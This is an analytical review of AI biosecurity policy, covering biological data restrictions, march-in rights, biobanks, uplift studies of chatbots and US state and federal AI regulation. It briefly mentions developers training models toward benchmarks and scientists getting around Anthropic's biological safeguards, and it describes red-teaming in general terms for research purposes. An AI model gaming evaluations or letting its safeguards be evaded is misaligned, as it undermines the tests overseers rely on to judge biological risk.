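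Withholding data also makes models worse, since their performance depends on the amount and variety of their training data. It can even make them less safe. If developers remove a whole class of dangerous molecules from the training data, the model does not learn to avoid designs of that kind.

They would prefer that the government improve public databases. Protein structures are already in one well-curated collection, but data on gene activity is scattered across small databases that each record it differently. NIST could set standards for how scientists record data and how databases store and protect it. A post on a National Academies study, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), likewise reports that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

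*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, makes the strongest recent case for restrictions on biological data. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with controls aimed at data that could give a model especially dangerous abilities, such as predicting which changes would make a pandemic virus more transmissible. The proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). More than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent misuse of such models.

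Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, the paper's senior author, wants legitimate researchers to keep their access. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu objects to posting hazardous data where anyone can download it anonymously. Even if a developer leaves such data out of a model, someone else can later train the model on whatever is still online.

The two positions overlap on the small set of data that nearly everyone would call hazardous, but they conflict over what to do when it is unclear whether data is hazardous. Batalis and Venkatram argue that because this is hard to decide, the effort should go into better databases. Pannu points out that some developers already exclude viral data voluntarily, and have to guess which data matters because no expert guidance exists. Pannu's argument is stronger on this point, because developers are excluding data anyway, and a published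 standard could well exclude less than a nervous company would by guessing.

The objection about usefulness is harder to answer. Controlled access lets an approved laboratory train on the hazardous data, but someone then has to decide who may use the resulting model. Restrictions would cause the most trouble during an outbreak, when scientists everywhere need the genome of a dangerous virus quickly. They make the most sense for new experimental results, since nobody can take back data that people have already copied. The government could restrict a narrow set of these results and still do nearly everything Batalis and Venkatram recommend for the rest.

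### Patents on publicly funded inventions

Venkatram has also written about who should benefit from American biomedical research. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and other recipients of federal money can patent what they invent with it and license the patents to companies. In certain circumstances, an agency can use "march-in rights" to require the patent holder to license the invention to someone else. In December 2023 the Biden administration published a draft framework under which agencies could consider a product's price when deciding whether to use these rights.

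Jack Corrigan and Venkatram defended that idea in The National Interest in April 2025. According to CSET's *Trump Should Not Abandon March-In Rights*, they argue that ignoring price would give companies "near-total control over the terms" on which Americans benefit from inventions they helped pay for. A drug can be on sale but too expensive for many of the taxpayers who funded the research behind it.

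The FTC (2024), the US competition regulator, had supported the draft for similar reasons. Opponents reply that Congress never meant march-in rights to control prices, and that companies won't spend heavily on developing an invention if the government may later license it to a competitor. CSIS's *Proposed Federal Use of March-in Rights Would Weaken American Innovation* makes the case against the proposal.

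A March 2026 Government Accountability Office report gave the critics some support. It found little evidence that march-in rights would meaningfully lower the price of life-saving medicines, according to Manchester (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the policy. If few drugs are affected, the policy would achieve less than Corrigan and Venkatram hoped, but drug companies would also have less to fear from it. Despite the op-ed's title, the Trump administration has since threatened to use march-in rights itself, according to American Action Forum's *Invoking March-in Rights*.

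### Biobanks and the new rules on both sides

In April 2026 Bloomberg interviewed Venkatram for a story on China's biobanks, large collections of biological samples and related data. He said that the idea of biodata as "sort of a strategic resource" had been spreading in the United States as people recognised the competition with China. In the published comment, he did not say whether the resulting restrictions were wise.

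Those restrictions had already changed the situation that Schuerger and colleagues described in 2024. On 4 April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from its controlled-access data, as Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Int'l Cooperation Projects* reports. The ban covers 21 datasets, including cancer records for 46% of the US population, according to the Bloomberg story, which the Miami Herald also ran as *China races to build record biobank to rival US drugs research*. Officials feared that foreign governments could use such data for economic gain or blackmail. The ban does not cover open databases like GenBank, so China has lost only some of its access to American data.

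The story also suggests that China's data was less ready for use than the 2024 report implied. Its biobanks have long been fragmented, with institutions collecting and storing data to different standards, a problem much like the one Batalis and Venkatram found in American databases. An anonymous scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences estimated that about 80% of China's bioscience still relies on US-based databases and that replacing them could take five to ten years. This is one person's guess, but it is consistent with the government's hurry to consolidate. The National Genomics Data Center has more than doubled the size of its files in two years and absorbed eight major databases.

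Chinese rules have meanwhile become more selective. In *Balancing openness and control*, an Atlantic Council brief that cites *China and Medical AI*, Thibaut (2026) calls the system "managed openness". China helps foreign companies take part in lower-risk work such as cancer drug trials, usually with a strong Chinese partner, but tightly controls genomic and population-scale data. Draft rules from May 2026 would have moved some lower-risk research from central security review to ethics committees.

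The National Health Commission published the final rules on 11 November 2026, effective the same day. According to Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026), they simplify approvals and filings but keep the main barriers. Foreign collection and storage are still banned, and joint research and sending samples abroad require the commission's approval. Officials can point to cases such as a smuggling ring, broken up in 2025, that had exported more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women, as described in Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026).

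A foreign drug company that wants to export genetic data from a Chinese trial may also need clearance from China's internet regulator, which runs a separate system for exports of personal data. Thibaut notes that approval under one system doesn't guarantee approval under the other.

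## Testing biological AI models and governing AI under uncertainty, late 2024 to 2026

In the December 2024 reply that questioned limits on biological data, Batalis and Venkatram divide testing AI models for biorisk into three steps: deciding what to measure, deciding how to measure it, and interpreting the result. Most of their warnings concern the last step, because it is easy to read too much into a test result.

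### What a model can do and what a person can do with it

Batalis and Venkatram distinguish tests of a model alone from tests of a model together with its user. A chatbot may answer a dangerous question correctly without giving a malicious user any real help, because the answer is already online or the user can't act on it.

Benchmarks test the model alone by grading its answers to a fixed set of questions. Two well-known benchmarks, GPQA and WMDP, include questions on chemistry and biology. A high score doesn't prove that the model can apply its knowledge to a new problem. Developers may train a model towards the test, or the questions may leak into its training data. Once every leading model scores near the top, evaluators can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish between them. Grey and Segerie (2025) add in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, that benchmarks often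 fail to show the upper limit of a model's abilities or to predict how it will behave in use.

Red-teaming and uplift studies evaluate a model by having people use it. Red-teamers try to get past the model's safeguards or make it misbehave. In an uplift study, some people do a task with the model and others do it without, and researchers compare the results. They can test whether the model makes a harmful task easier or makes a worse outcome possible.

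Differences among participants weaken these tests. Batalis and Venkatram cite a 2024 RAND study of attack planning in which participants' expertise probably mattered more than whether they had a chatbot. The results also need interpretation, because producing a plausible plan falls far short of carrying it out.

CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 explainer on Venkatram's publication list, presents the same argument for policymakers and adds a way to turn a broad concern into something measurable. For example, if the concern is that AI could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, evaluators might use a biology benchmark to approximate whether a model gives technically sound instructions, or measure how much time it saves someone in planning. Because nobody tests a model by carrying out an attack, every such measure is a proxy for the risk, and even a tester's mood on the day can affect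 the result.

### Why "could it produce something harmful?" is a poor question

A model that can stabilise a medicine can also stabilise a toxin. Any good model could therefore produce something harmful, so an evaluator learns little by asking whether it could.

A low score on harmful tasks is also hard to interpret unless the evaluator tests similar harmless tasks. Two models might each succeed on 20% of a set of toxin-related tasks, while on similar tasks with harmless proteins one succeeds on 20% and the other on 80%. An evaluator who tested only the toxins would rate them equally safe. But the model that does badly on both sets is weak overall, and its next version may be better at everything. The other has a specific gap, perhaps because its developer left toxins out of the training data.

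Batalis and Venkatram also pointed out that evaluators had developed most of their methods for chatbots. Evaluating biological design tools would first require working out which molecular features indicate risk. Evaluators could assess autonomous experimental platforms by counting how many steps of an experiment the system completes. Batalis and Venkatram suggested watching how ordinary users work with these tools, so that developers could spot unusual behaviour and prevent accidents. They wanted any NIST standard to state its limits and the kind of model it applied to.

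### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The National Academies study required by Biden's 2023 order, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025. It describes "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of biological AI tools, which supports Batalis and Venkatram's caution. It also assesses those risks more specifically than they could. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a post from a University of Virginia author, the committee found that existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins but were far from able to design a new virus that can replicate.

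The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy. If a certain kind of dataset becomes available, the government should watch for models with a related ability and assess the danger if one appears. One trigger is a model that can predictably generate a new virus capable of replicating. The strategy partly answers Batalis and Venkatram's complaint that nobody knew which questions to ask of biological models.

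Researchers have since come close to that trigger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological model that generated the genome of a significantly modified virus. The virus infects bacteria, not people, and one success doesn't show that a model can do this predictably. But the committee's distinction between toxins and viruses looks less secure than it did in early 2025.

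Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems now match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Uplift studies gave more mixed results. One found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon, but earlier studies, most of them small, had found little or no effect.

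Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without instruction on harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of building a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading chatbots with the safety filters off.

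Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group tended to get further through each task and did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference in cell growing fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

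This result is weak evidence that chatbots are safe. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish, but so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does count against very large gains from mid-2025 chatbots, at least for novices working without a teacher.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when all the work was on a computer. Their 57 novices worked on problems from eight benchmarks, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Access to chatbots raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

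Novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison is loose, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The chatbots often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests the novices weren't using them well. About 90% of participants with chatbot access gave no sign of trouble getting past safeguards, which is worrying, though some of them may never have encountered one.

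The two studies used broadly similar models but reached very different results, much as one would expect from Batalis and Venkatram's distinction. Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, particularly for someone who can't recognise a wrong answer. But both studies tested models from around mid-2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a statement from London in April 2026 in which experts warned that better AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case, partly because newer tools make fewer errors and may be easier to use.

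### Which doubts still hold

Batalis and Venkatram's warning about benchmarks looks even better supported now, because models have reached expert scores on many of them without a matching gain in novices' laboratory work. Human variation is less of an obstacle than it was when they raised it. With enough people, random assignment can separate the effect of a chatbot from differences in skill, which the RAND study could not do well. The remaining problem is task difficulty, since even 153 participants are too few if hardly anyone succeeds.

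Comparing studies is still hard, and the law limits what researchers can test. Bengio and colleagues note that a realistic study of weapons development could break national laws or international treaties, so researchers often have to use harmless substitute tasks. Researchers have also done much less testing of what AI adds for experts, though experts may be best able to use it.

The protein-stability argument holds for general abilities but is weaker for narrow ones. For example, testing whether a model can predict what makes a virus spread between people would be more informative about risk than testing whether it can predict protein stability. Such a model would still be useful for tracking outbreaks, so the test result would not settle who should have access to it.

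Red-teaming has a similar problem in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards. The company did not claim that they meant harm, so the safeguards may be too easy to evade, too restrictive for legitimate research, or both.

This uncertainty is a reason to favor measures that help whether or not AI adds much risk. In their 2024 reply, Batalis and Venkatram pointed to deterring attackers, controlling access to materials and preparing for pandemics. According to CSET's *Use all the tools of the trade* (2025), they described both the promise of new scientific tools for biosecurity and the need for stronger, adaptable safeguards in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 10 December 2025.

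Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any such safeguards. Another study found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and about three-fifths of those were fully open source. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so it also makes sense to invest in protection outside the model. Bengio and colleagues list DNA order screening, disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and antivirals that work against many viruses.

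### Taking governance proposals apart

Policymakers have to choose rules before researchers settle these questions. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025), by Narayanan, Ji, Venkatram and Ngor Luong, offers a method for doing so. The method is to identify what must be true for a proposal to work, then see which of these assumptions several proposals share.

They ask which risks matter, who should have main responsibility for oversight, who is assigned tasks and whether they can carry them out, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the goal. They apply these questions to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024.

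| Proposal | Author | Main overseer | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk | AI company | The company | Internal testing, red-teaming and monitoring |
| Zero Trust AI Governance | Three advocacy groups | Federal government | Existing consumer and competition law, independent audits |
| Frontier AI Regulation | 24 scholars | Government | Safety standards, disclosure and licences |
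| SB-1047 | California legislators | State government | Safety plans, audits and civil liability |
| Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks | Four US senators | A federal body | Reports on computing power, licences based on weapons-risk tests |

All five assume that safety standards or risk frameworks are necessary, that developers, users and government must share information, and that companies should disclose some information about how they develop AI. Four assume that the government has enough technical staff, that capable outside auditors are available, and that developers can put general guidance into practice. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that all of this is true yet. They cite research showing that auditors may lack independence and work to poorly defined standards.

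The proposals differ more on methods. Only some depend on watermarking AI output, tracing harms back to a model or monitoring who buys computing power. OpenAI focuses on managing risk when it releases a model, while others also want controls during development. The scholars and the senators favour licences, which SB-1047 does not require.

Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to use these differences to find out what people actually disagree about, since researchers can test some of the assumptions. They also suggest investing in things that several proposals need, such as better channels for sharing information, which would be useful under any of the five. Where many proposals rely on the same auditors, the government should check that those auditors can handle the work.

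This is sensible advice, although an assumption isn't more likely to be true because five proposals share it. The count also depends on which five are chosen, and a blank in the comparison may mean only that a proposal doesn't mention something. The comparison leaves out the question of when to act because the proposals rarely discuss it, which is a considerable gap for a technology that changes this quickly.

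Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047 in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and prohibited developers from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", including mass casualties from a biological weapon.

The bill is based on the assumptions that catastrophic misuse is dangerous enough to regulate and that California should do most of the overseeing. Companies would face civil liability, but the state would write the guidance and enforce the law. Someone who thinks only the federal government should handle national security would object to California's role, whatever they thought of the bill's details.

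The bill requires developers to judge whether a model could cause critical harm, auditors to check that developers have followed the law, and a state agency to keep the definition of a covered model up to date. If California can't hire people who understand both AI and biology, or if good auditors are scarce, these duties may not be carried out.

The bill uses computing power as a rough measure of danger, so a specialised biological design tool that needed much less could fall outside the law. It also depends on developers being able to fully shut down a model, which is realistic on their own servers but not for copies that other people have downloaded. Above all, it depends on someone being able to recognise an unreasonable biological risk before release. Hong and colleagues' trial shows how hard that is, because a developer could cite the result as evidence of safety and a regulator could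 reply that the trial was too small to show it.

The method shows that funding better uplift studies and independent auditors would have helped SB-1047 and would help most of the other proposals, but it doesn't settle whether California should have passed the bill.

### State laws and federal preemption

Narayanan and colleagues drafted their report before California passed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier AI, in September 2025. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their safety protocols and protects employees who report risks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*. By late 2025, at least 38 states had passed AI laws, and whether Congress or the president should block (preempt) such laws had become one of the main disputes in American AI policy.

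In June 2025 the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Ji, Venkatram and Narayanan opposed it in The Hill, warning that it would undermine American innovation and national security, according to CSET's *States are regulating AI when Congress won’t. Don’t take away their power* (2025). Supporters of preemption invoke the same goals.

Supporters of the ban mainly objected to the cost of conflicting rules. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending AI measures and expected a patchwork of state laws to hurt investment and new businesses. Thierer added that states could still pass general laws that didn't single out AI. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported the ban, while 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general criticised it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies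 Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (2025) instead proposed a three-year pause to give Congress time to write a national law. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It set up a task force to challenge them in court and moved to withhold some federal money, including broadband funding, from states with "onerous" laws, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. It also called for federal legislation. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* defends the order as a short-term check on the states while Congress fails to act. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite*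 (2025) argues that a president can't preempt state law by executive order and that Congress has not delegated that power.

Venkatram, Narayanan and Ji analysed the order in The National Interest on 29 January 2026. CSET's *The Complicated Politics of Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) says they discuss the legal, political and governance problems of trying to limit state regulation by executive order. Venkatram's publication list also includes CSET researchers' early analysis of the White House's AI policy framework and the prospects for near-term legislation, published in early 2026.

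The case for a federal law on biological misuse is strong because companies offer the same models in every state and an outbreak would not stop at a state border. But blocking state laws without a federal one would remove what rules there are on frontier AI and give companies less reason to publish their safety plans. Ji, Venkatram and Narayanan therefore had the stronger argument in opposing the 2025 ban, even if a good federal law might eventually justify overriding some state rules.

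By late 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed a law that generally overrides state AI laws or one that requires testing frontier models for biological risk. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to CFR's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Participation is voluntary, and the review covers cybersecurity. The administration had considered licences and compulsory sharing of models, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that both ideas met resistance from the technology industry and within the White House.
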